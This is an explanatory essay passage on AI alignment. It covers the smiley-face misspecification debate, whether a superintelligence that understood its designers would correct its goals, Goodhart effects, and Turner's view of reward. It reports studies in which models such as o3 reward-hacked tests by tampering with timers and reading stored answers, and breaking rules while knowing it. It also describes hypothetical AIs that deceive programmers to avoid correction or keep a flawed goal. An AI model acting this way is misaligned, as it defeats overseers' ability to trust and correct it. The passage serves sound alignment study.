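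A preference for simple rules could help or hurt when the examples are smiles. It favours real addition, which is much simpler than 992 memorised answers with arbitrary answers everywhere else. But it also favours "an upward curve beneath two dots" over the more complex "the expression of a happy living person". The research that Delzer and Bender review suggests that when several cues fit the labels, networks often learn the easy one, such as a watermark or a background texture. The same bias could explain both the success with addition and the failure with the watermark.

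A little variety in the training data can greatly change what a system learns, though. Another commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay described an experiment in which a system was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes, it learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many silly rules still fitted the data, but the system learned none of them. This supports Hibbard's claim that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from people, provided that somebody includes smiley faces in the training data. In the coin experiment, however, the researchers already knew that the coin's position might be a problem.

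So the labels don't settle whether molecular smiley faces count as smiles, as Yudkowsky said, but the number of possible concepts is no reason to expect the wrong answer. The record of trained networks is fairly encouraging for a plain smiley face that somebody thinks to test, but less so for the strange cases a planner might find.

Belrose and Pope give an example of such a case themselves. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something like telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They were arguing that such a system wouldn't scheme to blackmail the hospital, and they may well be right. But the classifier still gives the plan an excellent score even though the patient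 doesn't get an operation.

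## Whether a superintelligence that understood the mistake would correct it

A superintelligence would know that Hibbard never wanted molecular smiley faces, just as a system clever enough to compare thousands of plans for an operation could presumably work out that nobody builds a hospital just to keep the operating room clean. Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued that a machine can know what people want without *caring* about it. This was their answer to the usual objection to the smiley-face scenario, that such knowledge would stop the machine. In this sense, a machine cares about something if it affects how the machine ranks its possible actions, which doesn't require feelings.

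### Why knowing might not help

In his 6 June 2006 email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody gives the AI its code to look over and hand back if it does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." In 2011 he compared the opposite view to believing in a ghost in the machine, a mind that already has sensible motives, reads its own program and decides whether to follow it.

The planner that picks whichever action has the highest expected R, the recogniser's score, illustrates his point. Suppose it learns that its designers meant something else, and that it could replace the recogniser with one they would like better. It would rank that replacement by expected R, like any other action. If a galaxy of smiley faces scores 1,000,000 and the happy human world that the repaired machine would bring about scores 1,000, the planner keeps the old recogniser.

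Such a planner would still find it useful to know what people want, because this would help it predict what they will do. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay pointed out that a weak AI can earn only a few smiles by pleasing its programmers, a trivial number compared with what it could manufacture later. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to trick the programmers. It might even avoid disturbing ways of producing smiles so that they would think it had understood the moral point.

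But "the AI is the code" is equally true of a program whose code makes it stop and ask people, so the remark doesn't rule out a machine that corrects its goals. It does mean that something in the machine's design or training has to make it act on what it learns about its designers' intentions, because intelligence alone won't.

### The order of construction

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation), summed up this view in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and getting a heap of ashes. He argued that people forget one explanation, which is that it understood him but had no reason to do what he meant. A superintelligence would hardly be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody had built this one to hate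 him.

Bensinger argues that engineers can't just program a superintelligence to do what people mean, because they have to write its first version before it understands human values well enough to help. They start with a *seed AI*, a fairly weak system that can improve its own program. At that point, neither they nor the seed understands human values in much detail. The seed's goals determine which changes to itself count as improvements, so they shape whatever it turns into. By the time the superintelligence understands human values, it already has goals, and it will use them to judge any proposal to adopt new ones.

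An instruction such as "adopt the right values once you understand them" has the same problem. Engineers have to write it as code, including a test for which values are right, while they still understand the subject poorly. If the test is slightly off, the machine will get very good at passing a faulty test. Bensinger accepted that somebody might write a test that works, but he thought that doing so would mean solving the problem of making AI friendly, not getting around it.

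Hibbard's 2001 design fits this argument unusually well because engineers finalise the recogniser before anyone builds the capable planner. As the planner learns about the world, it will form its own concept of a smile, probably a much better one than the recogniser's. The machine will then have two concepts of a smile, and the recogniser's will still determine the score.

If engineers could reverse the order, they might use the better concept to set the score. This is roughly what Legg meant in 2023 when he talked about pointing at something already in the machine's model of the world. Bensinger expected capability to arrive before anyone knew how to do this. Far more people work on capability, and intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Engineers can also improve it a little at a time, because they can soon check whether a prediction was right or a program runs, but they have no such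 test for ethics.

Those are decent reasons to expect a shortage of safety research. They don't show that a machine must understand human concepts only late in its training, and Matthew Barnett has since argued that language models already understand many of them. If a machine understands these concepts early, engineers have a chance to make that understanding guide its choices, but they still have to do so.

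### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought the whole picture made no sense. He presented his case at a symposium in 2014 and posted a version online in 2015 as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, with the alternative title "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip". The nanny comes from a *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus worried that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore treated the smiley faces as another version of the same story. His argument runs like this:

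1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut a search short.
2. It concludes that it should put everyone on the drip. Its programmers protest that a design error led it to this conclusion, and everything it knows about people supports them.
3. It goes ahead. It must therefore treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption that Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
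4. So it knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible. A contradiction this large would spread through its reasoning.
5. A machine that ignores overwhelming evidence here has probably done the same thing throughout its development, in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore insisted that he was assuming only that the machine was consistent, not that it shared human morals. He expected a machine with this flaw to notice it and recommend its own redesign. The new design would use what he called "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single badly written goal can control the system. He counted about seven billion people as working examples of this kind of intelligence, and found no working examples of the rigidly logical kind.

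The main objection is to step 3. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explains that in Yudkowsky's view the AI would listen to the protests, understand them and accept that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. A commenter under Loosemore's essay made the same point with an example. Suppose the programmers write code called B001 to stand for benevolence and build the machine to maximise it. The machine may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but why would that make it maximise something else?

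This objection defeats the argument as Loosemore stated it. The machine believes that the drip maximises B001 and that people don't want the drip. Both beliefs are true, so they don't contradict each other. The programmers' evidence supports the second and has no bearing on the first, so the machine hasn't ignored any evidence and has shown no habit of doing so that would make it incompetent elsewhere. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but this knowledge neither changes what they want nor makes them incoherent.

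Loosemore complained that his critics were repeating the standard argument that his essay had already rebutted. He has a good case against one kind of machine. If programmers state the goal in words, such as "make people happy", the machine has to work out what the words mean, and its answer is a belief that can be wrong. A machine that decided "happy" meant "on a dopamine drip", and stuck to this when every English speaker told it otherwise, would be reasoning badly. Hibbard's 2001 machine has a recogniser that outputs a number, and doesn't interpret a goal stated in words.

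Loosemore also suggested a safeguard, "checking code" that consults the programmers whenever a plan might not match what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar idea in 2011, calling it extremely good but warning that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine wouldn't check with them before the rewiring. He accused Yudkowsky of tacitly assuming that efficiency outranks every other directive, and said a "trivial change" to the order of directives would put it lower.

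He was right that a rule against acting without permission is safer than a reward for satisfied programmers, because the rule can block a plan however well it scores. But "trivial" is too strong. The machine has to recognise a mismatch, an honest question and a freely given yes, and the planner may find cases just outside the designers' definitions. For example, it could describe its plan misleadingly, or persuade the programmers instead of rewiring them. Still, permission is probably easier to recognise than happiness, so a check like this might help a lot.

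### Treating the recogniser as evidence

A more thorough change would be to make the machine's goal what people want, rather than the recogniser's score. The machine would be uncertain about exactly what people want and would treat the score as fallible evidence of it.

Suppose the machine has two explanations for the labels on its training pictures. It gives 90 per cent probability to "smile" meaning the smile of a living person, and 10 per cent to it meaning any upward curve beneath two dots. Smiley faces are worth 1,000,000 if the second explanation is right and nothing if the first is. Helping people is worth 1,000 in either case. The machine has three options:

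- Making smiley faces immediately has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100,000.
- Helping people without asking has an expected value of 1,000.
- Asking people what they meant, and then acting on a truthful answer, has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 100,900.

Being unsure isn't enough to make the machine safe, because making the faces immediately still has 100 times the expected value of helping people. Asking people first is better than either, provided that asking uses up less than 900 units of value. A planner that maximises R has no reason to ask, because it expects 1,000,000 from the smiley faces whatever people say.

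This partly answers Bensinger's argument about timing. Engineers would have to settle in advance only how the machine learns from people, since what it learned later could change what it did. But they would have to get that right while the machine was still weak. If the machine treats any "yes" as good evidence of what people want, it can get one by lying to them. Yudkowsky made a related point in his 2008 exchange with Legg, saying that an unfriendly AI would naturally form a category of things that get human approval, and that this category would include bribes and deception. The machine might also become confident too early if the right explanation of the labels isn't among the ones it considers.

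### What Yudkowsky meant in 2008

People who followed Yudkowsky's work for years disagree about whether he thought the machine wouldn't understand its mistake or would understand it and not care. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued about this on the forum in 2022 with Jacob Cannell and Zack M. Davis, two other regular writers there.

Habryka wrote that "the problem was never that the AI won't learn human values". He recalled explaining to people about once every two weeks for a decade that the AI would know what they cared about but wouldn't care itself. Cannell replied that when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, it was much less obvious that an AI could learn complex human values *before* it became dangerous. Cannell therefore thought this was part of the problem as Yudkowsky saw it, and that Habryka was confusing two kinds of learning. In the first, a recogniser learns about happiness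 early and then serves as the machine's goal, as Hibbard planned. In the second, which nobody in the dispute doubted was possible, a superintelligence learns about human values later, as part of its general knowledge of the world.

Davis found the best evidence for Cannell's side in the 2008 essay itself. Yudkowsky wrote there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", not of coercing a machine that has its own desires, as novices think. Engineers have to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good", and no training data can fully mark out those boundaries. Davis took this to mean that the AI "won't care because it won't know". The examples failed to teach it goodness, so it ends up searching for something else.

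Habryka's side has good evidence too. In 2006 Yudkowsky had already said that the AI is the code. In a 2011 passage that Habryka quoted, Yudkowsky mocked Hibbard for thinking that a machine so intelligent could never be "stupid enough to thus misinterpret the code". Even the sentence about communication refers to training data that engineers can give the AI "during its childhood". Habryka took this to mean that engineers have to point the machine at the right thing early, before it develops goals of its own, and that its understanding as an adult comes too late.

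Habryka admitted that Davis's quotations were better than the ones Cannell had started with, and that Yudkowsky might have changed his emphasis between 2008 and 2013. He thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 picked up fuzzy human concepts. But he doubted that AIs would fully understand goodness while people could still change the AIs' goals. He also thought that even if an AI had a perfectly clear concept of goodness, nobody would know how to make the AI pursue it. Cannell thought this last step would be straightforward once a system had learned the concept clearly enough.

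Cannell and Davis read the 2008 essay better, since nearly all of it is about how examples fail to give a recogniser the intended boundary. Habryka is right about the 2006 email and about what Yudkowsky's colleagues were saying by 2013. The two readings are compatible, since "won't know" describes the recogniser and "won't care" describes the planner. The date matters mainly for interpreting later progress. Machines that learn human concepts from examples have removed part of the main obstacle if it was communication, but have helped much less if it was motivation.

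### Models that know they are cheating

By 2025 researchers could test the distinction on real systems. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers didn't intend. In an early example, a program steering a boat in a video game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race. Modern language models do understand such concepts.

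*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is mostly about OpenAI's model o3. One task asked o3 to write a very fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that returned the correct answer from the scoring system's memory and stopped the timer from measuring properly. When the evaluators asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its hacks were what the user wanted.

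The rate of reward hacking varied widely between sets of tasks. METR found it in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, including all 21 runs on one task. On HCAST, a broader set, it found only 8 cases in 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent). METR suggested that the difference might be because o3 could see the entire scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks.

They also tried telling o3 not to cheat on the task where it had cheated every time. They ran each version of the instructions 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack the score:

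| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs each, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so the table is poor evidence that any of the instructions helped or hurt. It does show that o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when plainly asked not to.

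The closest comparable results from 2026 come from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers hacking exercises where each model had to find a hidden code without breaking certain rules. Every model tested tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. But in some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) likewise notes that models sometimes disregard instructions not to cheat while citing those instructions in their reasoning.

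An experiment at Anthropic comes even closer to separating knowledge from motive. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a capable model on 80 kinds of task that it could cheat on. Afterwards, the model was willing to do serious harm in simulations to satisfy whatever was grading it, although it appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader. Before this training, the model never carried out the unauthorised attacks that it did afterwards. The training presumably didn't make it forget that people disapprove of such attacks, so it probably changed what the model pursued.

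These results count against Loosemore's fifth step. Current models are neural networks, which resemble his swarms more than his logical machines. They are highly competent, and some knowingly do what their users don't want. So a system can understand a task's intent, act against it, and remain generally competent.

The results are much weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. None of these models is the pure planner of the smiley-face scenario. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in the evaluation, so its cheating may have been a habit left over from training rather than an attempt to get the highest score. The models also had human instructions that conflicted with getting a high score, and they often followed those instructions. AISI found no clear trend with capability, and thinks that how a model is trained matters as well as its raw ability. Rogero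 found conflicting evidence across studies on whether more capable models cheat more often.

The newest figures suggest that training makes a big difference. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had become far less likely to cheat on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures show how often the models cheated, but not whether they knew they were cheating. The rates also depend on the test. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11 per cent on another benchmark, CheatBench, which was still the lowest of any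 model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

A low rate of cheating could mean that developers have taught a model to care about what users intend, or that it now cheats in ways the test doesn't catch. METR warned about the second possibility in 2025. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating the monitor misses. METR preferred to fix the loophole in the scoring function, which for Hibbard's machine would mean correcting the recogniser each time the planner found a mistake in it.

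## The case that machines have now learned human concepts

If the recogniser had already learned well what people mean by a smile, correcting it would be much easier. No program was close to this when Yudkowsky wrote *Magical Categories* in 2008. *Deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers on huge datasets, has since produced programs that draw convincing faces and give sensible answers to moral questions. Several researchers think this weakens Yudkowsky's objection, because a program that can learn what a face looks like might learn what people value in the same way.

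### Faces with noses

Katja Grace (2022) made this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), replying to a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could ruin the rest. For example, a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated again and again.

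Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But networks trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. She showed eight pictures from a website of computer-generated faces, without selecting the best. Almost none of the site's faces have obvious flaws, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. In her view, a network that learns from plenty of examples makes much smaller mistakes.

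Grace then asked how small the mistakes have to be. People's values differ, and people also learn them partly from examples, so a trained machine might differ from us no more than we differ from one another. More data should reduce the difference further. She allowed for one exception, a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything. Otherwise she found it hard to describe values that are close enough to ours to survive a lot of training but would still be disastrous.

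The molecular smiley face is a fairly good answer to that challenge. A recogniser could agree with people about every object that exists today and be wrong about one kind of object that a future machine could make. Its average error would be tiny. For this reason, Ege Erdil, who also writes about AI's future, objected to describing the difference between two sets of values with a single number. He argued that if they differ in any important way, they will differ a lot about some possible world.

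Ronny Fernandez, who liked Grace's argument, noticed another problem when he discussed it with Erdil. People can catch the network's mistakes because they can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, but they can't judge as easily whether a machine's actions have made the world better.

### Barnett's argument about language models

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, moved the discussion from faces to values. He distinguished two tasks for engineers. The first, which he called the value identification problem, is to specify a function that measures how good any outcome is. The second is to get an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. He thought OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had made the first task look much easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected.

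Barnett's evidence was how GPT-4 behaves in ordinary use. It usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it does what people mean rather than what they literally ask for. In an old story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should be unhurt. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made a similar point in 2017 with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at such tasks. He thought engineers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as a human's judgement.

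GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when people ask, which is important to this argument. A superintelligence might know exactly what people value but lie about it or stay silent, and then its knowledge would be no use to engineers.

Barnett claimed only that MIRI had expected two problems to be hard, identifying human values and getting an AI to care about them, and that the first now looked easier. He expected readers to misunderstand him, so he began with a disclaimer. He was not saying that MIRI's staff thought AIs would fail to understand human values, that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that anyone had completely solved the value identification problem.

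MIRI's staff have described their position differently. Soares wrote that most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, not in choosing what to point it at. Yudkowsky added a note to the story about the burning building, saying that it was about how much information human values contain and was not a parable about AI. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would be so good with language before it could match people at general science, and said that this had changed some of their views.

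Barnett has the stronger historical argument. Soares himself wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". And in 2010, Yudkowsky called it well said when someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger's concession also matters for the future, because his argument about the order of construction assumed that machines would understand human values too late for engineers to use that understanding.

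But Barnett's own definition requires a function that an AI can *safely optimise*, and everyday conversations don't test this. A model could misjudge far fewer plans than any person does and still be unsafe if a planner searched widely enough to find its mistakes. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement, and said that MIRI hadn't demanded it in its early essays. He may be right about the essays, but such a search would find a human judge's mistakes too.

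### Asking about molecular smiley faces

Turner had counted a language model's correct answer about molecular smiley faces as evidence against the 2008 essay. Paul Crowley, another commenter, thought Yudkowsky would have predicted the same answer, so it wasn't evidence against him. Developers train such a model to produce answers that human raters score highly. Crowley argued that because the model isn't powerful enough to take control of the scoring, its best way to get a high score is to tell people what they want to hear.

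Turner's defenders replied that a model can't tell raters what they want to hear about smiley faces unless it has learned what they think about smiley faces. "Answers that people will rate highly" is also a complicated human category, harder to learn than "things that make people smile". According to the 2008 essay, no training data can fully define such categories. One commenter said that, if so, we should expect a model to have learned some other category and to give strange answers as soon as the situation was new.

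This reply succeeds for the recogniser. If engineers only want to know whether something counts as a smile, they could use a correct answer to set the score, whatever produced it. The motive matters much more if they want to predict what the model would do with great power, because a sincere model and a flattering one would give the same answer. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4's apparent ethics might be fake, but he found it more plausible that its good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, as other things networks learn often do.

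Turner's check was also an easy test. Yudkowsky's essay, which contains the right answer, had been online for years, and the model may well have learned from it. A test on objects that nobody had discussed would be harder to pass, particularly if a search program chose them.

### The faciest possible thing

Soares agreed with Grace that AIs can work out what a face is. But he said, in a short reply that Bensinger passed on, that if you ask them for "the faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face. The long argument that followed under Grace's essay depended on how face-drawing programs work.

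The website that Grace used relies on a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The *discriminator* scores how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling photographs from the generator's pictures, while the generator gets better at making pictures that the discriminator scores highly.

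Write G for the generator, D for the discriminator and z for the random numbers. Once training is over, there are two quite different ways to get a picture:

- *Sampling*: choose z at random and output G(z).
- *Maximising*: search all possible pictures x for the one with the highest D(x).

The website samples pictures, while the planner in the smiley-face scenario chooses the actions that maximise the recogniser's score, R. This is like searching for the picture that maximises D. Grace's eight faces therefore show that a network can produce typical faces, but not that the picture with the highest D would be a face.

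Charles Foster thought that Soares's phrase "the faciest possible thing" was confused. He would have taken it to mean the generator's most probable face, which a user can get by setting all the random numbers to zero. He posted such a face, and it looked normal. If Soares meant the picture that a discriminator or some other recogniser scores highest, Foster didn't see why it mattered, since nobody uses these programs that way.

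Leo Gao answered that it matters because an AI pursuing a goal *would* use its recogniser that way. Someone who wants to write a very good essay doesn't want the most probable essay, which, he pointed out, would be a single word. They need a sense of what makes an essay good that stays reliable when they search hard for the best one. Another commenter, DaemonicSigil, predicted that if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would start to produce strange, inhuman pictures. An AI that keeps learning after people stop supplying labels would be in much the same position.

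Jacob Cannell defended Grace by pointing to *diffusion models*, a newer kind of image generator. They start with random noise and remove it step by step, while a second network steers the picture towards what the user asked for. More computing power makes the pictures more realistic, not more grotesque. Cannell expected future planners to work similarly, with one network proposing realistic futures and another steering towards good ones. Such a planner could still fail badly if the steering network was too weak, perhaps producing the equivalent of a lifelike picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy child. But he saw no reason why engineers would stop improving the steering network while they improved everything else.

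Cannell agreed with Soares that maximising a face score by itself gives poor results, as older programs had shown, but they disagreed about whether future AIs would do anything like this. Gao thought they would have to if people wanted them to achieve something new. He argued that steering works for faces because it keeps the picture close to familiar ones. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every sort of picture *except* faces would produce nightmarish faces, if it could produce them at all. He also thought that replacing the recogniser with many perfect human labellers wouldn't solve the problem, because a clever machine could build an impressive front with nothing behind it and the labellers would approve.

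Gao's argument is convincing against the 2001 design, whose recogniser is fixed, but less so against Hibbard's 2004 design. The later design resembles Cannell's proposal to keep retraining the recogniser along with the planner, although retraining could still correct the recogniser's errors too late.

Foster defended Grace more narrowly. He read her as claiming only that learned models of faces don't leave out anything important, and this is true. He accepted that it is very hard to build a recogniser that withstands deliberate attack, but doubted that a safe AI would need one. Another commenter suspected that a picture designed to excite the face-detecting parts of a person's brain as much as possible would look pretty horrible too. If so, people get by with concepts that would fail under this kind of search.

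### Whether a trained system searches for high scores

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner develops Foster's doubt into a general argument against assuming that a system trained with rewards will end up wanting rewards. Reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, but this doesn't make reward the network's goal. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If such a system had been rewarded for eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. He didn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimiser. A machine that Hibbard rewarded for human smiles might come to want to cheer people up and not care about the recogniser's score.

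In later essays Turner argued that the values of such a machine wouldn't need to withstand a search for whatever satisfied them most, because the machine wouldn't be doing that search. He used the example of someone who likes sweets. The liking consists of thousands of small influences on what the person does, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one, or planning to get some when they are hungry. If you removed one of these influences, the person would still like sweets. They aren't trying to maximize a score in their head by finding the strangest thing that counts as a sweet.

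He also compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about doing things that the mother would *judge* to be hard work. As the second child gets cleverer, the mother needs a way of judging that stays accurate for every plan the child can think of, whereas the first child has no reason to fool her.

Turner thought that an intelligent machine would even protect its values from mistakes. Suppose a machine wants to make diamonds and can predict that some lines of thought, such as imagining in detail a superintelligence that wants to manipulate it, might trick it into overrating a bad plan. It would avoid those thoughts, because being tricked would mean fewer diamonds. A machine that wants a high evaluation has the opposite motive, because a plan that tricks the evaluator would get it one.

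This fills a gap in Hibbard's argument about his marriage, which didn't explain why a machine would share his dislike of the doll and the tape recording. On Turner's account, Hibbard's values affect which plans he thinks about in the first place. Turner also suggested building such a machine by starting with a network that has already learned a lot about the world, then rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He admitted that this left open questions.

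Branwen has argued that Turner's claim covers too few systems. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the 2022 essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without having it plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites Branwen's view that reward *is* the target for a broad range of learning methods. Branwen thinks a system that plans with a model will pursue reward if it is clever enough. He includes language models, because they have learned to imitate people who plan. Hibbard wanted his machine to plan with a detailed simulation of the world, so the 2022 essay doesn't cover his design.

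Turner later responded to the suggestion that reward hacking by language models had proved him wrong. He said most reward hacking consists of doing a task in an unintended way, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, which is different from searching for whatever would get the most reward. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic's 2026 experiment shows that training can produce something close to a reward optimiser, at least when researchers set out to make one.

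The best reply to Turner came from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah objected that Turner had described how a machine exploits faults in a score it is given to maximise, but had ignored the danger that engineers might accidentally give it faulty values. The machine would then compete with people for resources to serve those values. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, since an AI with Shah's current values would probably do about as well as one with an idealised version of them. Shah seems to have agreed.

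Shah's values are human, however, and the harder problem is whether training would give a machine values that close to ours. A machine that valued happy people would have no reason to make molecular smiley faces, even if a recogniser inside it would respond to them. But photographs of smiling people fit more than one set of values, so training on them might instead produce a machine that values smile-shaped things and would make the faces without exploiting any error. Turner's argument removes the need for a recogniser that no search can defeat, which is a big improvement, but engineers would still have to find out which values the machine had learned.

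### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is now mainly about motives. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict, and they think a mature AI's preferences will be just as unpredictable and almost certainly bad for us. In an online appendix, they make a broader version of Crowley's objection to Turner, arguing that a language model's friendliness is poor evidence of what it wants because its developers trained it to sound friendly.

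In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that the same reasoning would make every kind act suspicious. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence we don't believe it. They also rejected the comparison with evolution. Evolution can only select genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network, so training is more like the learning a person does during their life. Someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

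The cookie example is less helpful than it looks. We trust the colleague because we have met many people and very few of them were poisoners, and we have no such experience with superintelligences. But this lack of experience also makes it hard to justify Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that an AI's preferences would be bad.

Both sides also cited bad behaviour by real models. Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix lists a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and presents them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that these are all recognisably human vices. They are, but a system that learned from human writing would probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its goals, so the examples are weak evidence for either side.

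Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed to models' strange behaviour on inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues thought this told us little, because they saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to regularly encounter inputs chosen to trip it up. In the smiley-face scenario, though, the planner chooses the inputs itself. Erdil raised nearly the same worry about Grace's faces in 2022, when he asked whether anyone would trust a face network's idea of a face if it were connected to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, and thought the answer was clearly no. He could now reply, as Turner does, that a trained system won't search its own values for mistakes, but the 2025 essay doesn't make that argument.

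Instead, it relies on engineers finding problems in each version of a model and fixing them in the next, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The low rates of cheating in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models of late 2026 give this approach some support. It works much better for mistakes that weak models make than for mistakes that only a machine able to build things nobody has seen before could make.

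## When optimising a good but imperfect score goes wrong

A search that finds things nobody has seen before may also find the recogniser's rarest mistakes. Some people conclude that a powerful machine's measure of value has to be exactly right. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the usual argument for this, that in a wide enough search the highest-scoring option may be no better, on average, than one picked at random. He adds that the argument isn't airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why a slightly wrong measure stops agreeing with the right one.

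An imperfect score can be quite safe to maximise, but only if a limit on its errors holds for everything the machine could make. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than 0.1. It could be 0.1 too high for the machine's choice and 0.1 too low for the best option, so the choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best, however long the machine searches. But engineers can measure errors only on the cases they test, so testing can't show that the limit holds for the rest.

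### Two kinds of error

The score is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. Suppose a planner has a million options. Their true values follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of the true values and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

- The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.
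- The highest of a million draws from a bell curve is, on average, 4.86 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner scores about 5.4.
- On average, 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 80 per cent of a score is true value, so the winner is really worth about 4.35.

The best option by true value would be worth 4.86, so the planner gets almost 90 per cent of what a perfect score would have given it. More searching also helps, raising the winner's true value to about 6.4 with a trillion options.

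Now suppose the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. (Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.) One example is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its standard deviation is again 0.5. Most errors are now smaller than before, but the largest of a million is typically about 34. The planner picks the winner almost entirely because of that error, and the winner's true value averages only about 0.1.

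The average error, its standard deviation and the correlation between score and true value (0.89) are the same in both cases, so engineers cannot use any of these figures to tell whether the score is safe to maximise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation can remain useful, become useless or do harm, depending on how heavy the tail of the error is compared with that of the goal.

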